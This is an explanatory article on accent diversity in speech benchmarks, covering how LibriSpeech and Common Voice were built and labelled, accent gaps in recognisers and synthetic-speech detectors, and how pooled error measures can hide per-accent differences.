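# Accent diversity in speech benchmarks and the testing of speech classifiers

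## Accents, speech corpora and speech classifiers

Speech technology includes dictation software, phone assistants, automatic captions, and tools that guess a caller's language or try to detect cloned voices. Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of recordings with known correct answers. A benchmark's accent diversity is the range of pronunciations among its speakers. That range is often narrow, and some collections of recordings include no information about it. A benchmark score is based on the speech of particular people, but the system will later process the speech of many others.

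### Accent, dialect and voice

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation shared by a group of speakers, including rhythm and melody as well as individual sounds. As linguists use the word, everyone who speaks a language has an accent. *AccentDB* (2020), which describes a database of non-native English, makes this point. It applies equally to speakers of Mainstream US English, the variety of American English that most English speech benchmarks treat as standard. Everyday usage tends to reserve the word for people who sound foreign or provincial.

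A dialect is broader than an accent because it also differs from other forms of the language in vocabulary and grammar. *Multi-Accent Mandarin Dry-Vocal Singing Dataset* (2025) notes that speakers of different Chinese dialects sometimes cannot understand each other, while people who speak Mandarin with different regional accents usually can. The distinction is less clear in English. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) gives Texan English as an example of an accent and, a paragraph later, of a dialect. The distinction still matters for testing, because a system can fail on a dialect's grammar even when it recognises the sounds. For example, African American English has a habitual "be" ("she be working" means that she usually works), which transcription systems misrecognise, according to *Toward Fair Speech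 Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies.

Some accents are regional. In the southern half of England, many people say "bath" with the long vowel of "palm", while most people further north use the short vowel of "trap". Such differences can change which word a listener hears. For example, some Scottish pronunciations of "pearl" sound like "petal" to an American.

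Other accents come from a speaker's first language. An L1 speaker of English learned it as a first language. An L2 speaker learned it after another language, and usually carries over part of that language's sound system. For example, many speakers of Indian English pronounce the "th" of "think" as a dental stop, in which the tongue touches the upper teeth and briefly blocks the air. Speakers of Mainstream US English let the air hiss through instead. In Indian English, "thin" may therefore begin with something close to a "t", but it still differs from "tin", because the Indian English "t" is usually made further back in the mouth, often with the tongue tip curled towards the roof. *Anuvani-LID* (Fernandes and Choudhary, 2026), a paper on identifying India's languages from speech, lists both sounds among the features that occur across the whole country. It puts the number of Indians who speak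 English at 128.5 million, nearly all of whom use it as a second or third language.

These pronunciations are regular, and Venkateswaran and Wayland (2026), in *Phonological Feature Posteriors and Cue-Specific Accent Perception in Hindi- and Tamil-Accented English*, trace them to the speaker's first language. Hindi has curled-tongue stops and a tapped "r", so Hindi speakers tend to use those sounds for the English "t", "d" and "r". Tamil has a different inventory of consonants, and the native English listeners in their study rated the accents of Hindi and Tamil speakers differently. "Indian accent" is therefore a coarse label. Svarah, a corpus of Indian English, has 117 speakers with 19 first languages among them. The same feature can also occur in unrelated accents. Dutch also lacks the English "th" sounds, and *The Case for a Quantitative Approach to the Study of Nonnative Accent* reports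 substitutes for them in all four of its comparisons between speaker groups.

Speakers share an accent with a group, but other differences between voices come from the body. Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, which changes the pitch and resonance of their speech. Men's and women's voices differ in pitch range, and age and illness also alter the voice. Speech systems make more errors on some of these voices too, so a careless comparison can mistake the effect of one difference for that of another. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. The creators of Fair-speech, a corpus for comparing groups of speakers, found twice as many transcription errors for men as for women. The men in the corpus were also far more likely to be African American, so sex probably explains only part of the gap.

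### What a speech corpus records

A speech corpus is a collection of recordings with transcripts or labels, which developers use to train or test speech systems. A typical entry has an audio clip, a transcript of the words (or a label such as "Tamil" or "synthetic"), a code that identifies the speaker, and metadata such as the speaker's age, sex, accent and first language, or the kind of microphone. Computing a score requires only the audio and the transcript or label, and the rest is often missing. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 66 open speech corpora in which over a third lacked the speakers' gender. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues examined 220 speech datasets and responded with a questionnaire for corpus creators that covers speakers' accents, dialects and speech impairments.

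Without the speaker code, nobody can check whether the same people appear in both the training and the test data. Fernandes and Choudhary report that on a benchmark for 12 Indian languages, accuracy at naming the language fell from 98.2% on speakers who were in the training data to 90.8% on new ones. A split that puts each speaker in only one part of the corpus is called speaker-disjoint. The code also lets a tester count people instead of clips when estimating a result's uncertainty.

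Corpora also differ in whether their speakers read a text aloud or spoke spontaneously, as in conversation. In spontaneous speech, people choose their words as they go, and they hesitate, repeat themselves and swallow syllables. Readers articulate more slowly and clearly, which makes their speech easier for software to transcribe. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), collects the error rates of strong systems from around 2023–4. Error rates were about 1.4% of words on the easier part of LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, 11% on calls between family members and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

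The same list has 16.2% for a set of interviews with African American speakers. Comparing that figure with the 1.4% mixes dialect with speaking style, because the 1.4% comes from people reading books and the 16.2% from people talking. A fairer comparison would use the same speaking style for both groups.

### Recognisers and classifiers

A speech recogniser turns speech into text. A speech classifier gives a recording a label or a score, such as which language it is in, how likely the speaker is to have depression, or whether it is bona fide speech (a recording of a real person) or synthetic. Much of the evidence on accents concerns recognisers, but it is also relevant to classifiers for two reasons.

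Many speech recognisers and classifiers start from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of audio without transcripts to convert short stretches of sound into lists of numbers that capture their main features. A developer adds a small output layer and trains the result on a specific task. Jurafsky and Martin describe a recogniser whose output layer chooses among 29 characters for each moment of sound. The language identifier that Fernandes and Choudhary built has an output layer that chooses among 23 languages, on top of an encoder that had learned from 279,000 hours of Indian audio. Detectors of synthetic speech are built this way too. The three that Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) tested in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* all descend from a design based on the encoder XLSR. If an encoder fails to distinguish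 some sounds of an accent, any system built on it may have the same problem.

The second reason is that some classifiers work on the transcript. Software that scores job interviews may transcribe the recording with a recogniser and then rate the text. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which commercial recognisers transcribed L2 speakers less accurately than L1 speakers in this setting, so the rating stage received worse text for L2 candidates.

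An encoder's properties do not settle how a classifier built on it will behave, because training for a task can change the encoder a great deal. Fernandes and Choudhary's system scored 0.362 when they trained only the layers above the encoder and about 0.84 when they retrained the whole network, on a scale where 1 is perfect and each language counts equally. Lin and colleagues also point to a large evaluation of emotion classifiers in which the encoders' biases did not match the finished classifiers' performance gaps.

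Accent also affects speech tasks differently. A recogniser has to output the same word however people pronounce it, so its training pushes it to ignore accent. A language identifier can usually rely on accent, since most speech with Hindi sounds in it is Hindi, but accent misleads it when a Hindi speaker talks in English. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) documents this error in widely used language identifiers, which label accented speech as the speaker's L1 or a related language. A recogniser set to English could transcribe such a clip correctly, so its error rate would not reveal the identifier's mistake. Conversely, a detector of synthetic speech does not need to recognise words, so it might work well on an accent that a recogniser transcribes badly.

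### Three error measures

A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words in its transcript, divided by the number of words the speaker said. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a caller says 13 words, including "left the portable phone upstairs", which the recogniser transcribes as "love to portable form of stores". Over the whole utterance, it gets six words wrong, leaves one out and inserts three, so the rate is 10 errors over 13 words, or 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

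Classifiers need other measures. The one that matters most to a person whom a system wrongly accuses is the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that a classifier wrongly flags. For a detector of synthetic speech, the negative cases are clips of real people. If the detector flags 12 of 400 such clips as synthetic, its false positive rate is 3%. Now suppose that 40 of the 400 clips come from speakers with one accent, and that 8 of the 12 false alarms are among these clips. The false positive rate is then 20% for speakers with that accent and about 1.1% for everyone else. The pooled rate of 3% hides this difference because larger groups count for more in the average.

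Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a clip is flagged as synthetic. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equally frequent. For example, on a set of 100 real and 100 synthetic clips, one threshold might flag 20 real clips and miss 2 synthetic ones, while another might flag 1 real clip and miss 15 synthetic ones. If a threshold in between flags 6 real clips and misses 6 synthetic ones, the equal error rate is 6%. This gives a single number for comparing detectors without having to agree on a threshold.

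Equal error rates can hide differences between accents. Each rate is measured at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, which the tester finds afterwards using the correct answers and which may differ between groups. A detector could have an equal error rate of 6% on each of two accents and still flag far more real speakers of one of them when a single threshold applies to both, as it normally would in use. Something similar happens in speaker verification, where software checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which the scores for under-represented accents became badly misleading as probabilities, although the system still separated the right voices from the wrong ones about as well as before.

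Pooling all the groups into one test does not solve this problem, because the large groups then determine the threshold. Kwok and colleagues showed this with three widely used sets of clips. The balancing threshold was −3.67 with all three sets at full size and 1.95 without one of them. When they cut that set to 10% and then 1% of its clips, the threshold moved towards 1.95.

### Robustness across populations

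Engineers use "robustness" in several senses. To test robustness to noise, they add traffic sounds, echo or telephone compression to their clips and measure how much the error grows. Robustness to attack concerns clips that someone has altered on purpose, for instance to get a cloned voice past a detector. For accents, robustness means that a system's error stays stable from one population of speakers to another. Lin and colleagues use the word in much this sense for a strand of research, distinguish it from tests under noise, and leave deliberate attacks out of their survey.

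A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, but the tests are not fully independent. Several studies in the survey found that the same background noise harms recognition more for some groups than for others. A stable error rate can also be high. A detector that flagged 30% of real speakers in every accent would be robust across populations but too inaccurate to use.

Testing for stability requires recordings from each population, and no corpus has them all. A test score estimates the error on people like those in the recordings. Applying it to speakers who are absent from the test assumes that their speech resembles the test speech in whatever respects the system relies on, and the score is no evidence of this resemblance.

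A speech classifier that does well on one corpus can do much worse on others. Fernandes and Choudhary cite a study of Indian language identification in which the equal error rate was 11.8% on test clips from the same corpus as the training data and 43.3% on clips from other corpora, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In their own pilot study, every version of the system scored about 98% on familiar data, so they built a harder test before choosing between versions. Results for the same group of speakers also vary between studies. Herron and colleagues note that some studies find that recognisers work less well for women than for men, others find the reverse, and at least one found that L2 speakers were recognised more accurately than L1 speakers. They attribute much of the disagreement to how researchers build and analyse their tests.

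A system may still work on an accent that is missing from its test. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech and 7.2% on Svarah, the corpus of Indian English. The Svarah rate is much worse in relative terms, perhaps not only because of accent, since the two corpora differ in other ways. But a transcript with 7% of its words wrong is still usable for many purposes. Finding the Svarah rate required recordings of 117 Indian speakers, because nobody could have worked it out from the LibriSpeech rate.

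## LibriSpeech: audiobooks read by volunteers

LibriSpeech is a corpus of about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks that volunteers recorded for LibriVox, a project that publishes free recordings of books in the public domain. Panayotov, Chen and colleagues described how they made the corpus in *Librispeech* (2015), and anyone can download it from OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* page. A recogniser they trained on LibriSpeech made fewer errors on the Wall Street Journal test sets of newspaper sentences read aloud than one trained on Wall Street Journal recordings. Within a few years LibriSpeech was the usual test for English recognisers.

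LibriVox does not seem to turn readers away because of their accents. In a forum thread called *Non-native-speakers' bad pronunciation & strong accents*, a teacher of English as a second language complained that many chapters were too hard to follow, and guessed that the volunteers who check recordings were too "nice" to say so. The speakers in LibriSpeech are therefore people who chose to read old books aloud, whatever their accent, rather than a sample of English speakers in general.

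### From audiobook to corpus

A LibriVox recording usually contains a whole chapter, but developers train recognisers on short clips with exact transcripts. Panayotov and colleagues collected the names of readers, books and chapters from LibriVox and found the text of most of the books at Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. They then aligned the audio with the text, matching the words to the seconds of the recording in which they are read, and cut the chapters into clips at pauses. According to Panayotov's 2014 README, hosted on DagsHub, they could cut the training clips at any pause longer than 0.3 seconds, but they cut the development and test clips only at pauses between sentences.

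*MLS* (Pratap, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes in more detail how such matching can work. It introduced Multilingual LibriSpeech, a successor to LibriSpeech with eight languages and about 44,500 hours of English. An existing recogniser first made a rough transcript of each clip. A text search then found the passages of the book that best resembled it, and an alignment algorithm chose the run of words with the highest score, adding two points for each matching word and subtracting one for each wrong, missing or extra word. That run became the clip's transcript, which removed most of the recogniser's mistakes. However, Pratap and colleagues discarded a clip if the rough transcript and the book differed by more than 40% of the words. Readers whose accents the recogniser handled badly probably lost more clips at this step than other readers.

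The makers of LibriSpeech also had to know who was speaking in each clip. They left out dramatic readings, which have several readers, and used software that tells voices apart to find other chapters with more than one speaker. They then put each reader in only one subset, so the corpus is speaker-disjoint. They also limited the minutes per reader, so that the most productive volunteers would not dominate, and balanced men and women both in number and in amount of speech. These are the resulting subsets, with figures from Panayotov and colleagues:

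| Subset | Hours | Most minutes per speaker | Women | Men | All speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| train-clean-100 | 100.6 | 25 | 125 | 126 | 251 |
| train-clean-360 | 363.6 | 25 | 439 | 482 | 921 |
| train-other-500 | 496.7 | 30 | 564 | 602 | 1,166 |
| dev-clean | 5.4 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| dev-other | 5.3 | 10 | 16 | 17 | 33 |
| test-clean | 5.4 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| test-other | 5.1 | 10 | 17 | 16 | 33 |

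The corpus has 2,484 speakers but no accent labels. Its speaker file, a copy of which MiniXC (2024) posted as *librispeech_speakers.txt*, lists only each reader's identification number, sex, subset, minutes of speech and LibriVox name, so it also lacks age and first language. To calculate a recogniser's error rate on the Scottish or Indian readers in LibriSpeech, a researcher would first have to identify them.

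### How a recogniser sorted the speakers

Panayotov and colleagues sorted LibriSpeech's speakers into "clean" and "other" by a recogniser's error rate, not by judging the sound quality. They trained the recogniser on part of the Wall Street Journal corpus and, to help it with vocabulary, gave it statistics on which words tend to follow each other in each book. They then ran it on the audiobooks, compared its transcripts with the book text, ranked the speakers by word error rate, and split the list roughly in the middle. The half with lower error rates became "clean" and the rest became "other".

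The ranking was meant to make the first two training sets better recorded on average, "with accents closer to US English". In the README, Panayotov describes the method as "very crude automated means" and cautions against relying on it completely. A noisy room, a cheap microphone, an unusual reading style or an unfamiliar accent can all raise the error rate, and the ranking does not distinguish between these causes.

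A few readers have described their own accents on LibriVox's *Accents Table*, a wiki page. Four British readers who are also in LibriSpeech are all in train-other-500. One lists BBC English, two list RP (the prestige accent of England), and one lists south-east England. A fifth, whose accent is "slightly northern English, slightly Welsh", is in train-clean-360. Five people are too few to prove anything, but this is roughly what one would expect if a recogniser trained on American newspaper readers sorted the speakers.

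The sorting made test-clean an easy test. Its 20 women and 20 men are a random draw from the "clean" half, so an earlier recogniser had already transcribed all of them relatively well. When a new recogniser gets 1.4% of words wrong on test-clean, that figure is for speakers selected in this way.

The speakers in test-other are harder to transcribe, but they are not the hardest. Panayotov and colleagues ranked speakers from easiest to hardest and drew test-other from the third quartile, between the 50% and 75% marks. They seem to have ranked the "other" pool separately, in which case both test sets leave out the hardest eighth of all speakers in the corpus. If they ranked all speakers together, the test sets leave out the hardest quarter. Either way, these speakers' recordings are in the training data, so a recogniser can learn from them, but no LibriSpeech score measures how well it transcribes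 them.

Pratap and colleagues deliberately made the English test set of Multilingual LibriSpeech harder by choosing readers whose rough transcripts had more errors than those of 80% of the speakers in LibriSpeech's "other" development set. They then had people correct the transcripts. The set has 42 speakers, again without accent labels. The test sets for other languages have fewer speakers. The Dutch set has six and the Polish set has four, too few to cover the regional accents of either language.

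### What forty speakers can miss

Even without any sorting, a set of 40 people will often leave out a minority accent. If 2% of the readers in a pool have a certain accent, about 45% of test sets of 40 randomly chosen readers would include nobody with it (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45), and another 36% would include exactly one reader with the accent.

One reader has little effect on the overall score. If a recogniser gets 2% of words wrong for 39 readers and 30% wrong for the fortieth, its overall error rate is 2.7%, assuming everyone reads the same number of words. A recogniser that is slightly worse for everybody could get the same score. Without accent labels, a tester who noticed the outlier would also have to work out whether the accent or the microphone caused it.

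Sorting by error rate makes such omissions more likely. If 2% of readers have this accent and three-quarters of them end up in the "other" half, they make up only 1% of the "clean" half. A random draw of 40 speakers from that half includes none of them about 67% of the time. Even without sorting, a tester would need 149 random speakers to bring the chance of missing the accent below 5%, and might still get only one speaker who has it.

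### Two studies from 2021

Testing a recogniser by accent requires recordings with accent labels. In *English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System* (2021), Cámbara, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues tested a recogniser trained on the English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech. They used 321,000 clips in 15 accent groups from Common Voice, a corpus of sentences read by volunteers, many of whom had given their accent. The error rate was lowest for speakers from the United States, Canada, Ireland, England and New Zealand, and up to 10 percentage points higher for some other groups, especially those with Asian accents.

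Cámbara and colleagues explained the gap by the accents in the training data. As evidence, they cited LibriVox's wiki, which suggested there were 48 readers from the United States and Canada, 26 from the United Kingdom, and one or two each from countries such as India and the Philippines. This evidence is weak because the American, Canadian and British readers add up to 74, while the English training set has 5,490 speakers. LibriVox also warns that its table is incomplete and sorts readers by where they live, which may not match their accents. The table currently has no readers from Ireland or New Zealand, although the recogniser did well on both accents. Similarity to American or British pronunciation may matter as much as the number of speakers with the same accent, as Cámbara and colleagues also mention.

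The size of the gap is also uncertain for the smaller groups, since there were only 33 speakers from Singapore and 22 from Bermuda, compared with 1,068 with Indian accents. Cámbara and colleagues calculated an error rate for each clip and averaged over the clips in a group, so people who recorded more clips counted for more. Volunteers also used their own equipment, so differences between groups could come partly from their microphones. Still, the Indian result is based on more than a thousand people, and an average over the whole, mostly American corpus would have hidden it.

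In the other study, *ASR4REAL*, Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve (2021) asked whether recognisers that did well on LibriSpeech also did well elsewhere. They tested nine publicly downloadable research models and Google's commercial service. One test set was the part of the ALLSSTAR corpus in which people with different first languages read the same text, so differences in vocabulary could not affect the comparison. Others contained English read by Indian speakers, speech by non-native speakers in the European Parliament, and conversations. They calculated each speaker's error rate and took the median across speakers, so that a few very bad results could not dominate.

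The table shows the median error rates of two of the systems. The first is a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks without transcripts and then on LibriSpeech's training data. It had the lowest error rate of the ten systems on both LibriSpeech test sets, and Google's service had the highest.

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Google |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.15% | 6.9% |
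| LibriSpeech test-other | 4.35% | 13.4% |
| Same text, many first languages | 7.92% | 8.18% |
| Indian speakers reading English | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| Non-native speakers in the European Parliament | 20.4% | 16.0% |
| Conversations with students | 34.5% | 21.9% |

On the Indian recordings and the student conversations, Google's service had the lowest error rate of all ten. A developer who used LibriSpeech scores to choose between it and the research model for Indian users would have picked the research model, which did worse on the Indian recordings. The research model probably scored better on LibriSpeech because it was trained almost entirely on audiobooks and also used a language model of audiobook text. Google did not publish what its service was trained on.

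Error rates also varied widely between accents within a single test set. When everyone read the same text, the wav2vec 2.0 model's median error rate was 5.24% for its best accent and 19.4% for its worst. All ten systems did best on native speakers and had trouble with second-language speakers from Asian countries. In conversations with African American speakers, every system also made more errors for people from poorer backgrounds. Men and women had similar median error rates in most of the tests. Riviere and colleagues concluded that LibriSpeech was "no longer a good reference" for evaluating recognisers.

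These results are for 2021 systems, and recognisers have since improved a great deal, including on accented English. But the finding that a LibriSpeech ranking can reverse on other speakers depends as much on the test set, which has not changed, as on the systems.

### LibriSpeech in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use LibriSpeech. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, calls it a standard for comparing recognisers. *Learning from Distribution* (2026), on language models that process speech, measures transcription by averaging results on test-clean and test-other. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) uses the 2,620 clips of test-clean to find out which error measures agree with people's judgements of transcripts. Makers of deepfake datasets also reuse LibriVox recordings as examples of real speech.

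The best-known public ranking of recognisers also includes LibriSpeech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that compared 86 systems as of March 2026. On short English clips, it ranks them by their average error rate over eight test sets, including test-clean and test-other. Each set counts equally regardless of length, so the 73 readers in LibriSpeech's two sets account for a quarter of the average but only about 6% of the audio. The other six sets include meetings, company earnings calls and European Parliament recordings, so a system can no longer reach the top by doing well on audiobooks alone.

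Some researchers now supplement LibriSpeech with other corpora when accents could matter. In *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities*, Nicolaou and Efstratiou (2026) trained software to erase speech from care-home recordings, so that sensors could monitor daily activities without capturing conversations. They trained it on LibriSpeech's train-clean-100 and tested it on test-clean. They then tested it on 109 speakers with a range of English accents from the VCTK corpus, and on clips from Common Voice, and found that the results carried over.

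A newer problem is that recognisers can adapt to the benchmark. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silenced spoken numbers in test clips and checked whether 11 recognisers would output them anyway. On LibriSpeech, the top models produced the missing number in about 40% of cases. Context could explain some of these correct outputs, so they also collected 2026 recordings by 14 new LibriVox readers, who could not have been in any of the models' training data. Several models recovered the numbers slightly less often on the new recordings. LibriSpeech also spells some words in two ways that sound the same, such as "anyone" and "any one", and eight of the 11 models matched the spelling in a given clip more often than chance.

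This makes it harder to measure the effect of accent by comparing LibriSpeech with an accented corpus. The gap between the two scores may reflect accent, recording conditions and whatever advantage the recogniser has on a benchmark that has been public since 2015. New recordings by LibriVox readers would remove much of that advantage, but they would still need accent labels.

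## Common Voice: crowdsourced clips with self-reported accents

Common Voice is a collection of short recordings by volunteers, who can state their accent when they contribute. Unlike LibriSpeech, it therefore has accent labels for at least some of its speakers. Mozilla started the project with English in 2017 and opened it to other languages in 2018. By December 2025 it had 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, according to Mozilla's *Release live* (2025). The recordings are in the public domain, though Mozilla forbids attempts to identify the speakers. Researchers use them to test speech recognisers, language identifiers and detectors of synthetic speech.

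### How a clip gets into the corpus

*Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019) describes how clips are collected and checked. A volunteer reads aloud a sentence shown on a website or in a phone app, using whatever microphone they have. Other volunteers listen to the clip and vote on whether it matches the sentence. A clip is marked valid after two votes in favour or invalid after two against, so it never needs more than three listeners. Clips that have not yet received two matching votes are grouped as "other".

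Mozilla asks listeners not to reject a clip because the speaker's accent differs from their own, but to reject it if the pronunciation makes it impossible to understand. Whether a listener can understand a clip depends partly on which accents they know, so the voting may remove some of the strongest accents, much as sorting by error rate may have done in LibriSpeech's test-clean. In version 25.0 of the English data, listeners had rejected 12.1% of clips. Mozilla does not break this figure down by accent, but anyone could, because each clip comes with its votes and the speaker's accent label.

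Each entry also has a speaker code and, if the speaker chose to give them, their age group and gender. The official training, development and test sets contain only valid clips, share no speakers, and never repeat a sentence.

Ardila and colleagues set the size of the test set with a formula from opinion polling, aiming for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence. In version 25.0 this gives 16,403 English clips. The formula treats clips as independent, but ten clips from one person provide less information about a population than one clip each from ten people. It also doesn't ensure that any particular accent is well represented. If the test set had the same mix of accents as the whole English corpus, about 19 of its clips would have Welsh accents.

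### Who has recorded English

Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 2.57 million English clips, totaling 3,766 hours from 99,724 speakers, as of March 2026. Version 26.0 followed in June and grew by 598 hours across all languages, according to Mozilla's *Release live* announcement. The English data grows slowly. Version 23.0, from September 2025, already had 98,579 English speakers, according to Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*. The mix of accents in the table below has therefore probably not changed much since March. The last column shows clips per speaker.

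| Self-reported accent | Clips | Speakers | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 572,552 | 10,918 | 52 |
| England | 203,338 | 3,419 | 59 |
| India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka | 152,535 | 3,011 | 51 |
| Canada | 98,459 | 1,214 | 81 |
| Australia | 69,328 | 941 | 74 |
| Scotland | 68,091 | 267 | 255 |
| Southern Africa | 60,057 | 429 | 140 |
| New Zealand | 20,763 | 229 | 91 |
| Ireland | 11,204 | 266 | 42 |
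| Philippines | 7,492 | 207 | 36 |
| Hong Kong | 7,004 | 190 | 37 |
| Singapore | 4,712 | 110 | 43 |
| Malaysia | 4,235 | 154 | 28 |
| Wales | 3,032 | 119 | 25 |
| West Indies and Bermuda | 1,161 | 74 | 16 |
| South Atlantic islands | 332 | 9 | 37 |
| Other | 199,478 | 1,651 | 121 |

Most speakers never state an accent. Assuming that Mozilla counts nobody under two accents, the speakers in the table make up only 23% of English speakers in the corpus but recorded 58% of the clips, about 64 each compared with 14 for the rest. A test restricted to labelled clips is therefore mostly a test on the keener volunteers, who may have better microphones or more practice at reading aloud. About 22% of speakers give their gender and 23% their age, so a researcher who needs age, gender and accent together, as in one test of synthetic speech detectors on version 16.1, can lose more clips.

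Speakers of US English recorded 39% of the labelled clips, nearly three times as many as speakers from England, the next largest group. American clips outnumber Singaporean ones by about 120 to 1. Common Voice still has a much wider range of accents than LibriSpeech is known to have, and its 110 speakers from Singapore are enough for a rough estimate of the error rate on their accent, if the tester reports it separately.

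The number of clips can be a misleading measure of how much evidence there is. Scotland has almost as many clips as Australia, but from 267 people instead of 941. The Scottish speakers average 255 clips each, and a few of them may have recorded thousands. The Spanish part of the corpus is even more uneven. In Mozilla's Spanish datasheet for version 25.0, the 1,379 speakers with a Mexican accent make up 5% of its speakers but account for 52% of the clips. Averaging over clips therefore measures mostly how well a system handles the people who recorded the most. Testers can avoid this by averaging over each person's clips first and then over people, or by capping the number of clips per person.

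Some accent categories are very coarse. The label for Southern Africa, which covers South Africa, Zimbabwe and Namibia, appears in the data files as "african". Someone who reads only the files could easily mistake results on these speakers for results on Nigerians or Kenyans, whose accents have no category in the table. The code "bermuda" also covers the Bahamas, Jamaica and Trinidad, so the 22 "Bermuda" speakers that Cámbara and colleagues tested may have included Jamaicans. India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka share one label, although Hindi and Tamil speakers pronounce English differently.

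Every clip is a read sentence of fewer than 15 words, and the average clip lasts 5.3 seconds. About 93% of the English sentences come from Wikipedia, such as "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney." Everybody reads the same kind of text, which makes accents easier to compare, but researchers cannot use the corpus to test how well a system handles a dialect's grammar or spontaneous speech. Volunteers can now also answer questions in their own words, and Mozilla publishes the answers separately. The English download of Mozilla's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026) was 459 megabytes, compared with 88 gigabytes of read speech.

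### From a menu to free text

Until mid-2022, contributors could state an English accent only by picking from a menu. Mozilla then added a field where they could type their own description. Contributors can now use the menu, the field or both, and can list several accents.

In *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, Reid and Williams (2023) studied how contributors described their accents. They extracted 14,822 accent entries from version 11 of the English data, one for each speaker who had given an accent. They merged descriptions that meant the same thing (there were about ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States") and split those that combined several descriptors. For example, they split "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" into a place, a named accent and a marker of strength. This left 164 distinct accents, 16 from the menu and 148 typed by contributors.

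About two-thirds of the 164 were places. There were 42 countries, 44 regions within countries, 10 cities and 15 areas larger than a country. The rest were of many kinds:

- the speaker's language background, such as "non-native speaker"
- the strength of the accent, which people usually played down ("mild", "little bit")
- the style of speech, such as "academic" or "educated"
- particular sounds, such as "heavy consonants"
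- the quality of the voice, such as "sultry" or "sassy"
- mixtures, such as "International English"

Reid and Williams had expected people who wrote "European" or "Slavic" to add a country, but few did. They speculate that some speakers may not want to identify with a particular nation, given the history of these regions and current conflicts. Or people may think "Slavic" describes their accent well enough.

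Few people gave these descriptions. Seventeen speakers wrote "Midwestern United States", eight "non-native speaker" and six "European", and many other descriptions came from one person each. The free-text field was only months old, so most of the 14,822 speakers had probably used the menu. Seeing the menu may also have influenced what people typed. The study shows the range of things people mean by their accent, but not how common each kind of description would be if everyone had to write their own. The published paper used version 13, a newer release of Common Voice. Reid announced on Mozilla's forum that the same classification also worked for Kiswahili, an East African language.

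### Should speakers describe their own accents?

Reid and Williams argue for self-description mainly because country labels hide so much variation. Two people whose speech is labelled with the standard code for Australian English may sound quite different, especially if one is a migrant. With a free-text answer, speakers decide how to describe their own accents, instead of whoever built the corpus, and they can mention a region, a first language or a mixture. Testers can also merge detailed descriptions later, but they cannot divide a coarse label once the recording is made.

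The case for fixed categories is that a test needs groups with enough speakers. If only one person writes "Northumbrian English", that group is too small to test. Someone has to decide whether to group that person with northern England, England or Scotland, and if another tester decides differently, their results for "the same" accent are not comparable. Mozilla's *Common Voice v24 English* (2026), a set of Australian recordings for a tutorial, consists of "Australian-clustered accents", so someone had to sort the labels first. Menu answers don't need this sorting, and people who sound alike are more likely to pick the same menu entry than to type the same phrase.

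Common Voice doesn't verify the accent labels that speakers choose or type in. Listeners vote only on whether a clip matches its sentence. Someone who grew up in Warsaw and lives in London could reasonably choose "England English", type "Polish" or do both.

Reid and Williams suggest that Mozilla could ask contributors separately about things such as region, first language and strength of accent. For testing, this seems better than a single menu or text box. The Speech Accent Archive, another corpus in their review, records where each speaker was born, what their native language is and how they learned English. People can answer such questions without judging how they sound, and testers can group speakers by the answers. However, fewer people may answer if there are more questions, and over three-quarters of Common Voice's English speakers already skip the one about accent.

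Reid and Williams point out that detailed labels also make it easier to train software that recognises accents, which the police could use to pick out suspects or call centres could use to treat callers differently. They decided that the value of checking systems for bias outweighed this risk.

### Pooled and per-accent averages

With accent labels, a tester can report a per-accent average instead of a pooled average over all clips. This is the mean of the accent groups' error rates, so each group counts equally.

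Suppose that 95% of the clips in a test come from speakers with a majority accent, and a classifier gets 5% of them wrong. The other 5% come from speakers with a minority accent, and the classifier gets 25% of those wrong. The pooled error is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%. Now suppose that an update doubles the minority's error, so that the classifier is wrong about half of their clips:

| | Majority error | Minority error | Pooled average | Per-accent average |
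|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5% | 25% | 6% | 15% |
| After the update | 5% | 50% | 7.25% | 27.5% |

A developer who watches only the pooled figure sees an increase of 1.25 percentage points and might mistake it for a side effect of some other change. The per-accent average rises by 12.5 points.

The per-accent average depends on how the tester divides people into groups. If the majority in the example consists of Americans and Canadians, and the tester counts them as two accents with 5% error each, the per-accent average before the update is (5 + 5 + 25) / 3 = 11.7% instead of 15%, even though the classifier and the clips are the same. Two per-accent averages are therefore comparable only if they use the same categories, which is another argument for fixed categories.

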